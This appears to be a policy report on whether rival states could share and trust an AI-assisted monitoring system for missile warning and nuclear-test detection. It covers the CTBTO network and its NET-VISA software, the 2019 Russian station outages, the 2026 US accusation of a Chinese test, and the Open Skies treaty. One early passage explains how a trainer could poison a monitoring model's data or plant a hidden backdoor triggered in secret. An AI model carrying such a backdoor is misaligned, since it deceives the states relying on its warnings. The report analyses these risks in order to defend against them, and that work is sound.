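# Could Rival States Share and Trust an AI Monitoring System?

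## What a shared monitor would do and whom it must satisfy

A shared AI monitoring system would be a set of sensors and computers that two or more rival states rely on for the same warnings, with an AI model interpreting the sensor data. Governments already monitor one another with their own satellites, radars and other intelligence sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. The United States plans to add AI to its national warning systems. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that the head of US Strategic Command described AI to the Senate in 2025 as central to modernising nuclear command. With a shared system, however, each government would have to act on warnings from equipment or software that an adversary had helped build or run. As of December 2026, no two adversaries have disclosed that they run such a system.

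Suppose an infrared satellite detects a burst of heat over the sea, a few hundred kilometres off the coast of country B. The signal might come from a missile leaving a submarine, a civilian rocket, a burning tanker or a fault in the detector. B's rival, A, has minutes to decide which, since an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and one from a nearby submarine much sooner. B's leaders know they ordered no launch, but they can see A's bomber crews running to their aircraft and must judge in the same few minutes whether A believes the alarm or is using it as a pretext. Now suppose a shared monitoring system reports to both governments that the signal is probably not a missile. A will wonder whether B rigged the sensor, and B will wonder what else the sensor has been sending to A.

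The report in this story is an early warning, which means it reports an attack, or preparations for one, soon enough for someone to act. A missed launch leaves a country exposed, and a false alarm may start a war. Incident detection means establishing after the event that something happened, such as a nuclear test or an AI system breaking into a foreign network, and if possible who was responsible. Experts have hours or days to argue over the evidence, as they do with signals from the worldwide sensor network for detecting nuclear tests. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), Beijing and Washington agreed in September 2026 on an AI incident channel, which would carry news of such events between governments.

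The remaining task, de-escalation, means helping two alarmed governments stand down. The monitor then has to convince the accuser and the accused at the same time, usually that something is not happening, such as a second launch or a troop movement. This is hard to establish because data can be correct without being complete, a distinction Brotz draws in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*. A sensor that covers only half the sky can correctly report no launch in its view and still miss one in the other half.

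Rivals could also choose how much of the monitoring system to share. The least demanding arrangement is an exchange of data, in which each state runs its own sensors and passes on what it chooses. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) notes that the United States and Russia were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches in November 2025. They did so under a 1988 agreement, although notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, had stopped. A state that receives such a notice has only the sender's word and whatever its own satellites can confirm. A state can even offer evidence without any agreement, which UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposes calling "demonstrative verification".

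In a co-verified system, one side runs the monitor, or each side runs its own, and the other side can check it by opening the hardware, confirming which program is running, and trying it on test signals. In a jointly operated system, the rivals build and run one monitor and receive its results together. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sketches something close to this, a technical secretariat under joint American and Chinese governance that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories to catch undeclared training of large AI models. Daley presents it as hypothetical and assumes that both governments want the warning.

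De-escalation is the strongest reason for joint operation. In a crisis, two separate systems can disagree, and a notice from B that it has not attacked does little to reassure A. De-escalation also leaves the least time to check anything.

### From sensor to decision

In each of these arrangements, a sensor takes a measurement, a communications link carries it, a model classifies it as, say, "missile" or "not a missile", a report goes out, and people decide what to do. In the American system, which Saltini and colleagues describe from public sources, satellites, ground radars and aircraft send data to command centres, where software raises an alert once a signal passes a preset threshold. The alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, and senior officials cross-check it before deciding on further action. Because much of this system is secret, Saltini and colleagues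 have to infer where AI will be used. They expect its main use to be merging the sensor data, to tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms.

The two-sensor rule greatly reduces false alarms. A detector that checks once a minute and mistakes the background for a launch once in every 100,000 checks will raise about five false alarms a year. Two such detectors with independent errors would both raise a false alarm in the same minute about once in 19,000 years. Real sensors are less independent than that, since the same unusual weather may fool both. Using a single model to merge the two feeds can also undo much of the benefit, because a flaw in the model affects how it interprets both.

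The host state, on whose territory a sensor stands, can cheat by shielding the sensor, unplugging it or feeding it false signals, which is called spoofing. A satellite is harder to reach, but a state can still place decoys on the ground for it to photograph.

Whoever owns the cable or relay station that carries the readings can alter them, drop them or replay old ones. In *Authentication in Arms Control*, Tolk (2015) therefore asks for assurance that the data came from the specified equipment within the designated time window, and that nobody changed them afterwards. The time window matters more for missile warning than for most arms control, because a genuine reading that arrives ten minutes late may be useless.

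Whoever trains the model or supplies its training examples could tamper with it. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describe data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that teach the system a mistake, often one that nobody notices until the system makes it. A trainer might also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. Even honest training is difficult, because few real examples exist of some important events, such as the failure of a warning system. Hruby and Miller therefore expect developers to supplement the real examples with simulations. If A writes the simulations, the model learns A's idea of B's missiles, but if B supplies real signatures, it gives away intelligence about its own weapons.

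Governments can influence what the system reports more subtly than by tampering with equipment, because someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. A government that fears surprise attack will want a low threshold, while one that fears accidental war will want a high one. Either can bargain for a setting that suits its forces.

Finally, a shared monitor depends on the people it reports to. Hruby and Miller warn that people may trust a machine's results too little as well as too much, and a leader can pretend to disbelieve an inconvenient report. Better equipment also does not settle how much doubt a government should accept. Daley recalls the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a seismologist,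 and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

### Two demands that pull apart

Both sides can cheat, so both want assurance, but of different kinds. Authentication assures the receiver that the data are genuine and the equipment unaltered. Certification assures the host that the equipment reveals nothing beyond what the two sides agreed. Brotz, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reduces both to one test of whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and has no additional functions.

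Equipment from one side passes that test only for that side. If B builds the sensor on its own soil, A cannot rule out a switch that hides launches. If A builds it, B has to allow a box that might contain a hidden transmitter into a military site. Buying an ordinary commercial instrument does not solve the problem, because Brotz treats an instrument as belonging to whoever last had sole control of it. An instrument that B buys and keeps in a cupboard until A's inspectors arrive therefore counts as B's.

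Engineers have worked hardest on this problem for nuclear warheads, where an inspector wants to confirm that an object is a warhead and the owner wants to hide its design. The usual remedy is an information barrier, which encloses the measurement and releases only a simple result, such as whether the amount of plutonium exceeds an agreed figure. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, note that the barrier also hides most of what would let the inspector believe the result. They add that each side will insist on being the last to examine the equipment in private, though only one can be.

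Their proposed solution relies on random selection. The two sides design the instrument together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The receiver then picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to take apart. Suppose B prepares ten copies and rigs five of them. The chance that A uses a rigged copy and takes a clean one home is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent, and that is the best B can do. Half the time, A takes home a rigged copy, which is evidence of fraud. Taking more copies home improves A's odds. Both sides must guard the copies throughout, however, and in 2012 the authors thought the method's practicalities were poorly understood. They also assumed that both parties wanted the agreement to succeed. Six years later, *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Tolk and Benz, 2018) described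 satisfying host and receiver at once as a continuing challenge.

AI makes both demands harder to meet. MacArthur and colleagues forbid either side to put a "black box" into the design, meaning any element that the other side does not fully understand. A neural network is close to a black box for everyone, including its makers. Hruby and Miller observe that engineers can read a network's parameters and still be unable to establish why it arrived at them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with traditional treaty monitoring, which relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. That paper is about inspecting AI, but the contrast applies at least as well to using AI as the inspector. A and B may agree on every pixel of an infrared image and still have no shared reason to accept the model's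 interpretation of it.

The two states could test the model instead of trying to understand how it works. They could assemble recordings of known launches and known false alarms, and measure how often the model classifies each correctly. This would give a fair picture of ordinary performance, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor, whose trigger the testers don't know, or to predict how the model would perform in a crisis unlike anything in the recordings. Alternatively, the two states could share only the data and each run its own model. They would then not have to agree on a model, but their models might give different answers.

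The host worries about leakage, meaning anything a monitor reveals beyond the answer it was meant to give. Daley argues that better analysis detects more cheating but also extracts more secrets from harmless-looking data, including stored data that future systems may analyze better than current ones can. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves its rival less certain and more insistent on access. If Daley is right, a more capable monitor could make agreement harder to reach. Daley supports the argument with reasoning and history but no measurements. Even so, anyone who proposes AI as the answer to old disputes about inspection has to address it.

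### The cryptographic tools

Proposals for shared monitors lean on a handful of cryptographic techniques, each of which secures part of the chain.

A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file to serve as its fingerprint. NIST, the US standards institute, calls a hash secure if nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint or construct a file that matches a given fingerprint. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the fingerprint. A and B can therefore each keep the fingerprint of the model they approved and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy in the machine. A match shows that the copy is identical to the model they approved, including any backdoor it already had.

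A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown the message, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. A sensor that signs its readings protects them from undetected changes as they travel over a cable an adversary controls, but it will also sign a spoofed reading. The US government approved two new signature standards in August 2024 because quantum computers threaten the current ones, as NIST's *Digital Signatures* explains. A monitor meant to last for decades would need signatures that resist quantum computers.

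A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. In principle, B could house a computer that works on A's secrets without B being able to read them. Attestation is a signed statement from such hardware identifying exactly which program it is running. Typically, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone who relies on the statement must therefore trust the manufacturer, and few governments would trust a rival's chip factory.

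A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B might prove that the approved model returned "no launch" for a recording whose hash B had already handed over, without showing A the recording. The technique is still immature for large AI models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 design for checking what AI data centres are doing, recommends re-running random samples of the work on computers cut off from any network, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback. Small, simple devices do the hashing and comparing there, and only one side needs to trust each device.

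Even a flawless proof depends on the measurement it starts from. If B has covered the sensor, B can still prove rigorously that the model detected nothing. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, a talk to a joint arms-control meeting in Beijing, Marleau (2015) insisted that authentication and certification apply to the whole system, including whether a relevant measurement took place at all.

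There is no working example of such a monitor, so the evidence on whether rivals could share one is indirect. The test-ban network, shared observation flights and missile-warning centres show what adversaries have tolerated, mostly with people interpreting the data. Researchers have also compared treaties to see whom states allow to monitor whom. Cryptographers have worked out what two parties who distrust each other can check in theory, and engineers have built small-scale prototypes of AI go-betweens. The rest of the evidence comes from attempts to deceive monitors, simulated crises, forecasting contests and experiments on how far people trust a machine's advice.

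## Test-ban monitoring: a shared network that already uses machine learning

The International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors for detecting nuclear explosions, is the closest thing today to a jointly operated system. The United States, Russia and China all host stations in it and receive its data. Since 2018, a machine-learning program has helped the network's analysts find events they would otherwise miss. The network can detect incidents but is too slow to warn of an attack, because its first automatic list of events takes about an hour to appear. It is still the best available example of rivals accepting a machine's results from shared equipment.

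The network is meant to check compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. 187 states have signed and 178 have ratified, but the treaty cannot take effect until nine more of the 44 states listed in an annex ratify it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, therefore runs the network provisionally.

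### From the stations to the bulletin

The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 321 planned stations and 16 laboratories in 89 host states. By the end of 2025, the organisation had approved 293 of the stations as meeting its technical standards.

| Station type | Planned | Approved by end of 2025 | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Ground shaking, sent continuously |
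| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | Ground shaking, sent on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, radioactive gases |

Only the radionuclide stations can show directly that an explosion was nuclear, and a well-sealed underground test may release nothing for them to collect. The network depends mainly on its seismometers to monitor underground tests.

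Local operators run the stations. Fifty host states have signed agreements with the organisation on how it may work at their sites, and 42 of those agreements are in force. Hosts also pay for the routine upkeep of the auxiliary seismic stations, and Sundod, Pereira and colleagues (2026) report that many hosts lack the money to do it well. The organisation's engineers get access even in states wary of foreign inspectors. In 2025, two radionuclide stations in China received maintenance visits, and Russian operators attended a training course at Dubna, north of Moscow.

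Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, devised a way to authenticate seismic readings to guard against tampering by the countries that host the stations. Having many stations also helps, because a large underground explosion shakes seismometers in many countries, and a host that doctored its own readings would have to make them agree with recordings it does not control.

The recordings travel by satellite, internet and other links to the International Data Centre in Vienna, at an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. Software there picks out "detections" at each station, moments when a signal rises above the background. It then identifies which detections at different stations came from the same event and issues three lists of events, about one, four and six hours after the recordings. The first list draws on the primary seismic and underwater stations. The software uses this list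 to choose which auxiliary stations to request data from, and the later lists add those recordings and the slower infrasound signals.

Analysts review each event on the third list. They remove false events, separate signals that the software has merged, correct locations and add events it missed. In 2013 the automatic list contained 54,327 events and the analysts' list 42,782. The official bulletin is shorter still because it includes only events that appear clearly at three or more primary stations. Every signatory can get the raw recordings as well as the bulletins, and the organisation supplies software that national data centres can use to redo the analysis done in Vienna.

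Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, final judgement on the nature of an event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties", so the test-ban organization in Vienna does not rule on whether an event was a nuclear test. This makes the network easier to join, because no government has to promise in advance to accept anyone else's verdict. But two governments can also interpret the same seismogram in opposite ways without breaking a rule. The shared monitor imagined earlier would give A and B a verdict, which no state has agreed to let this network do.

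### Two decades of trials before the treaty

Governments never built the global network that experts advocated in 1958–60, and in 1963 they could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. The next attempt began with technical work rather than a treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could detect and identify seismic events together (Ringdal, 1994). The group designed a system for exchanging data, tested it, and revised the design.

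According to Console in *The GSE Story*, countries exchanged mainly measurements, such as a wave's arrival time, in the first trial in 1984. Anyone who receives only a measurement has to trust the person who read the seismogram. In 1987, the Group of Scientific Experts agreed on a second trial that added full recordings, which anyone could read again. The group reported that experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and Iran were among those who had presented national work by then.

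Ringdal described the third trial as a test of rapid data collection and distribution under realistic operating conditions. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) drew lessons from it while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. Some of the people involved also moved to the new organisation. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish defence researcher, chaired the group from 1982 to 1996 and then led the new organisation's working group on verification for ten years, according to the Asan Institute's *Asan Plenum*.

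The trials probably made the network easier to accept, because by 1996 seismologists on each side had worked with the other side's data for years and knew what conclusions it could support. The trials' contribution to the treaty itself is hard to judge, since the Cold War had ended and the main nuclear powers were giving up testing for other reasons. The trials show that rivals can build and test a monitoring system before they agree on what to do with its results.

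### How NET-VISA infers events

On an average day in 2013, the analysts confirmed about 117 events. Each had left traces at several stations, mixed with noise and traces of other events. Network-processing software sorts these traces, and for most of the network's history that software was Global Association, a program from the 1990s. It lays a grid over the globe, tries combinations of detections at each point, and resolves conflicts between them using rules with many hand-tuned settings.

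NET-VISA, which Nimar Arora developed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, starts from a probability model of how detections come about. The model covers:

- where events happen, using a map of past earthquakes plus a small chance of an event anywhere, because a country could test a weapon in a seismically quiet place;
- how waves travel, meaning when each kind of wave should reach each station, from what direction and how strongly, and how far real readings stray from those predictions;
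- what stations miss and what they record by mistake, including the chance that a given station overlooks an event of a given size, the rate of false detections, and the trailing echoes that follow a real signal.

The program then runs the model backwards. Given the detections, it looks for the set of events that best explains them, using Bayes' rule:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

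Suppose the model starts with odds of one in a million that an event happened at a certain place and minute, before any data are included. Four stations have detections at the right times, and each detection is 100 times more likely if the event happened than if it was noise. Multiplying the starting odds by 100 for each detection gives 100⁴ ÷ 1,000,000, or odds of 100 to 1 in favour. A fifth station, which normally records nine out of ten such events, has recorded nothing, and this cuts the odds to 10 to 1. If the fifth station were a noisy one that records only one such event in five, its silence would cut the odds only to 80 to 1. Older location methods ignore the stations that recorded nothing.

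The program can't check every possible set of events, so it searches. It treats each detection as the possible first wave of an event and proposes an event to match. It then reassigns detections among the proposed events and tries 100 small random changes to each event's place, time and size, keeping the best. Finally, it drops any event whose detections are better explained as noise.

Some evaluators worried that the earthquake map might lead the program to dismiss an explosion in a place with few past earthquakes. North Korea's 2013 test is somewhat reassuring. On the program's logarithmic scale, the unlikely location counted 12.7 points against the event, while the event's total score was 821.5. The largest location penalty for any event the program found in that year's data was 23.8. When many stations record an event, their evidence easily outweighs a penalty of that size, but it would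 do so less easily for a faint event recorded by two or three stations.

### What the program finds and what it misses

Arora's *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* found that NET-VISA missed around 60 per cent fewer events than Global Association, the software in use. The organisation's own figures for July 2018 to July 2019 show a similar reduction, of 55 per cent. Global Association's list contained 69.75 per cent of the events in the analysts' bulletin and NET-VISA's contained 86.36 per cent, so NET-VISA missed about 14 per cent of them and Global Association about 30 per cent.

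The bulletin is an imperfect standard for comparing the two programs. Analysts had started from the older program's list, which favours that program, but by 2018 they were also adding events that NET-VISA had suggested, which favours NET-VISA. NET-VISA also did better in a trial on data from 2013, before any analysts used it in their daily work.

NET-VISA still missed about one bulletin event in seven. In 2013 the analysts' list included eight independently confirmed events that neither program had found. More than half of the events on each program's list were not in the bulletin, although some of those were real events too small to qualify. NET-VISA also found events that people had overlooked. Two analysts who rechecked three days of finished work accepted 42 of its 116 additional candidates as real.

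Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA as an additional scanner, reviewing Global Association's list first and then whatever else NET-VISA found. Qorbani, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive analysis prospective on implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC bulletin production*, compared the 1,200 days after the change with two earlier periods of the same length. The analysts' list grew by 4.6 per cent, or about seven events a day, and Qorbani and colleagues could not explain the increase by changes in the world's earthquakes or in the network. The gain is much smaller than a 55 per cent cut in misses might suggest, because analysts had already been catching many of the older program's misses by hand.

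*Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reported that the organisation was still testing the program for full operational use. In 2025, the signatories' working group on verification accepted a proposal to have analysts start from NET-VISA's list and to let authorised users in every signatory state see it. Analysts still decide what counts as an event. The approval came 16 years after the first conference poster about the idea, in 2009.

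### Why analysts stayed in charge

The treaty's Protocol requires human analysis alongside automatic processing, so the organisation could not hand the bulletin over to a program, nor did it want to. Kushida, Kebede and colleagues (2017), who worked there, reported that NET-VISA performed better than the existing software but argued for caution in replacing a key part of the processing, given the organisation's role and its international context. They put the new results into the analysts' usual workstation so that people could check them. A false report of an explosion in a nuclear power's territory is harder to retract than an error by an ordinary earthquake service, which can correct it the next morning.

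Some of the program's errors would matter politically. It is somewhat weaker on events more than 300 kilometres down, although there are few of these to judge by. Nobody can set off a bomb at that depth, so if the program wrongly placed a shallow explosion there, people would have a reason to ignore the explosion. Over 15 months, the program also listed 16 per cent more events than the older software worldwide, but more than twice as many in one area around the eastern Mediterranean, most likely because it made far more use of a single station on Crete. Many of the extra events in that area were real, but a government there might reasonably ask why the program was finding so many.

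The program originally took its statistics from about two months of analysts' recent decisions and updated them every week. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors* that experts worried an error in the weekly training could disrupt operations. They trained the program on about ten years of data instead. In a test covering roughly eight weeks, the share of the analysts' events that it found rose from 77 to 78 per cent. The states approved this version.

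The longer training period has two further advantages for rivals. If a state approves a model and keeps its hash, a weekly update will no longer match that hash. A host could also skew two months of training data by letting a station deteriorate, so that the program would give less weight to the station's silence during a nuclear test. Ten years of data would be much harder to skew.

NET-VISA is also easier for governments to check than most AI would be. Each number in it stands for something a seismologist can look up and dispute, such as how often a station in Siberia misses a small earthquake. A neural network's numbers can't be checked this way. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) describes a successor that works directly from the raw recordings and keeps quantities with a physical meaning. Separate screening steps and human experts, rather than NET-VISA, distinguish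 bombs from earthquakes, and they can often do it well. For example, such methods showed that two small events in northern Iran in October 2024 were natural, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years of Nuclear Monitoring* (2025).

Rivals also share some of the tools and expertise. The American national data centre contributed an interface for analysts, and 25 national data centres tried it and sent back comments. CTBTO's *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2025) lists a researcher from an American national laboratory and one from a Moscow institute on the same machine learning panel at the organisation's 2025 conference. Chi (2025), in *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, invited researchers to bring further methods to Vienna in May 2026.

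### When the Russian stations went silent

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. The explosion was not a nuclear test. That October, Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

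The network's seismic and infrasound stations picked up the explosion. Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and on 13 August those at Bilibino and Zalesovo did too. These stations might have collected particles that showed what kind of reactor was involved. Their operators reported communication and network problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was no business of the test-ban organisation. He had a point, since the treaty was not in force. Later in August the organisation announced that stations were working again and sending the missing data.

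Stations sometimes stop transmitting for innocent reasons. In 2025 the network's communication links were down 3.4 per cent of the time, mostly because of power cuts and maintenance. If outages were independent, the chance of four particular stations all being down at a given moment would be about 1 in 750,000. But four stations in one country may share suppliers, engineers and communication lines, so they can fail together without anybody ordering it. The timing made many people outside Russia suspicious, and nobody could confirm or dispel the suspicion from the network's own data.

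Authentication does not help when a host withholds data, because it only detects falsified data. The states could agree to treat unexplained silence as a breach, or put enough sensors in neighbouring countries to make withholding data pointless. A two-week delay is a nuisance for test-ban monitoring, but the data may still be useful when they arrive. In a missile crisis, a ten-minute interruption would be enough to defeat the monitoring.

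### The alleged Chinese test

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno, by then the undersecretary of state for arms control, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also alleged that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock.

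Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation in Vienna, responded the same day. He said that the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on that date, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this. Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) that Floyd's statement fully proved the accusation was "completely groundless".

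On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said the event had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich time with a magnitude of about 2.75. In a second statement that day, published by CTBTO (2026), Floyd said the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The network could identify events consistent with nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far below that. Floyd said "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from these data alone.

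The two statements can both be true, but someone who read only the first could easily conclude, as Li did, that the network had looked and found nothing. The second makes clear that it had recorded something too faint to interpret. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention the two events the first time, and suspects that American officials and the organisation may have been in contact between the two statements. A neutral body that expects both sides to quote it would do better to state its detection limit in the first sentence of any denial.

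American officials then used the same network for the opposite purpose. Kimball (2026) reports in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that they claimed data from one of its primary stations, in Kazakhstan, showed a nuclear explosion of 10 tonnes. In these exchanges neither government challenged the recordings, but each drew stronger conclusions from them than the organisation did.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that specialises in detecting nuclear tests, said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It found a small signal at 9:18 and estimated that, if this was an explosion, its yield was 3 to 15 tonnes. The signal's compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which can indicate an explosion, but small earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded the signal. NORSAR also could not determine the location precisely. The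 coordinates that Floyd gave for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts both more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. Osugi also wrote that no one had announced finding radioactive traces.

Decoupling makes such a faint signal harder to dismiss. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that setting off an explosion in a cavity in hard rock could make its yield look 20 to 40 times smaller. China tested in granite and similar rock at Lop Nur. If the event was an explosion that looked like 10 tonnes, it could have been 200 to 400 tonnes, which fits the American claim that China was preparing tests of hundreds of tonnes. But this calculation shows only that the accusation could be true. It applies equally to other small tremors near test sites, most of which are earthquakes.

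NET-VISA would not have resolved this. It works best when it can combine detections from many stations, but by NORSAR's account only the station in Kazakhstan had a usable signal, and the bulletin requires three. Comparing a new signal with recordings of past tests at the same site might work better. Two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whom Liang cites, wrote in 2020 that such comparisons could let the network detect explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites. The organisation is developing software for this, for states that ask for closer analysis. However, the technique works best when the new explosion is close to an old one, and it cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size.

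The organisation has sometimes overstated what the network can detect. In a statement reproduced by KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre, the organisation's head says that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Below about 500 tonnes, that is true only in favourable places. A trusted network can make matters worse below its detection limit. A government that wants to deny an event can cite the lack of a detection, and one that wants to allege an event can pick out a single trace and use the network's reputation to make it seem credible.

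For doubtful cases, the treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections, where a team could look for radioactive gas and other traces near the suspected explosion. None of this is available until the treaty enters into force. The organisation has kept preparing, and chose Namibia for a full-scale field exercise in 2026, its first since 2014. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* says about 150 tonnes of equipment will be shipped there. States could also act without the treaty. Kimball recalls that in 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration and earlier co-author with Miller of the study of AI risks, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's underground experiments.

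Both sides have stayed in the network despite the dispute. The CTBTO approved a new Chinese infrasound station in 2025. In April 2026, two months after the accusation, the United States was close to completing its share of the network with a station in Antarctica, according to a CTBTO headline. By September, American officials were holding quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal amid these doubts, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

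On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve American detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the kind of hidden testing that Washington alleges. If the experiment succeeds, American seismologists may be able to interpret faint signals with more confidence. But Chinese officials would have little reason to believe them unless the Americans shared the recordings and the method, and let others repeat the analysis.

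## Shared observation: Open Skies, the Sinai sensors and satellites read by AI

For nearly two decades, American and Russian crews photographed each other's military bases from the air, with officers of the photographed country on board. They did so under the Treaty on Open Skies, which was signed in 1992, took effect in 2002 and had 34 member states at its height. Unlike a seismic station, which records whatever shakes the ground, a camera has to be flown to its target, and the country flying it may learn more than the host meant to show. The negotiators therefore had to agree how sharp the pictures could be, who could examine the equipment and who would get copies.

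### How one side's camera became acceptable to the other

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) allows four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each. Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects at which they still show up as separate.

| Sensor | Sharpest resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres |
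| Infrared scanners | 50 centimetres |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 metres |

Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that only the still and video cameras were in use at the end of 2021. A picture with a resolution of 30 centimetres is sharp enough to tell one type of vehicle from another. Describing a vehicle's dimensions and layout requires a resolution of about 6 centimetres, according to a 1996 American government table that Morić and Korda reprint.

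A camera takes sharper pictures at lower altitudes, so the limit on resolution in practice sets a minimum altitude for each sensor. The host lays out a calibration target near the airfield, and either side can ask the aircraft to fly over it to confirm what the camera can resolve. Every sensor also has to be commercially available to all member states, so no state has to admit a device it cannot buy and study.

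Before a new type of aircraft could fly, every member state had the right to take part in certifying it and its sensors. The treaty required certification of only one aircraft of each type. If a state later suspected that another aircraft of that type carried different equipment, it could demand a demonstration flight and send its own people along.

An observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice. Its aircraft arrived with covers over the sensors that nobody could remove from inside the aircraft, and the host could inspect it until four hours before take-off. The observers handed over their route only after landing in the host country, at least 24 hours before the observation flight. The host could propose changes for reasons such as weather or safety but could not put any place off limits. The aircraft could not circle over one spot or transmit data in flight. At least two of the host's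 monitors flew with it, and on larger aircraft one more sat at each sensor console.

Hosts could also insist on supplying the aircraft themselves, but they then had to fit it with all four kinds of sensor at the full permitted sharpness. The observing state inspected these sensors, just as the host inspected any equipment the observing state supplied, and sent its own representatives on the flight.

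The two sides sealed the film together after landing, and officials from one could watch the other develop it. Any other member state could then request a copy. If the aircraft had carried duplicate cameras, the side that had not supplied the aircraft chose which of the two original negatives to keep. Someone who tampers with one of the two cannot know which one the rival will take, and the random selection that MacArthur and colleagues proposed for warhead instruments relies on the same reasoning.

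These safeguards took time. At least four days passed between the first notice and take-off, and the state developing the film might have ten more days. The notice also let the host suspend sensitive exercises (Congressional Research Service, 2019). After such a delay, a troop build-up that lasts for weeks is still visible, but a missile launch is long over.

### Restricted routes and two withdrawals

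By December 2021 the member states had made 1,580 flights, of which Russia conducted 646 and received 449, according to Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021). The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to *The Open Skies Treaty*, a background paper for Congress. Some flights monitored crises. Ukraine invited such flights in 2014, and Rammer (2021), in *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*, describes one that six states, including the United States, made over eastern Ukraine after Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels in the Black Sea.

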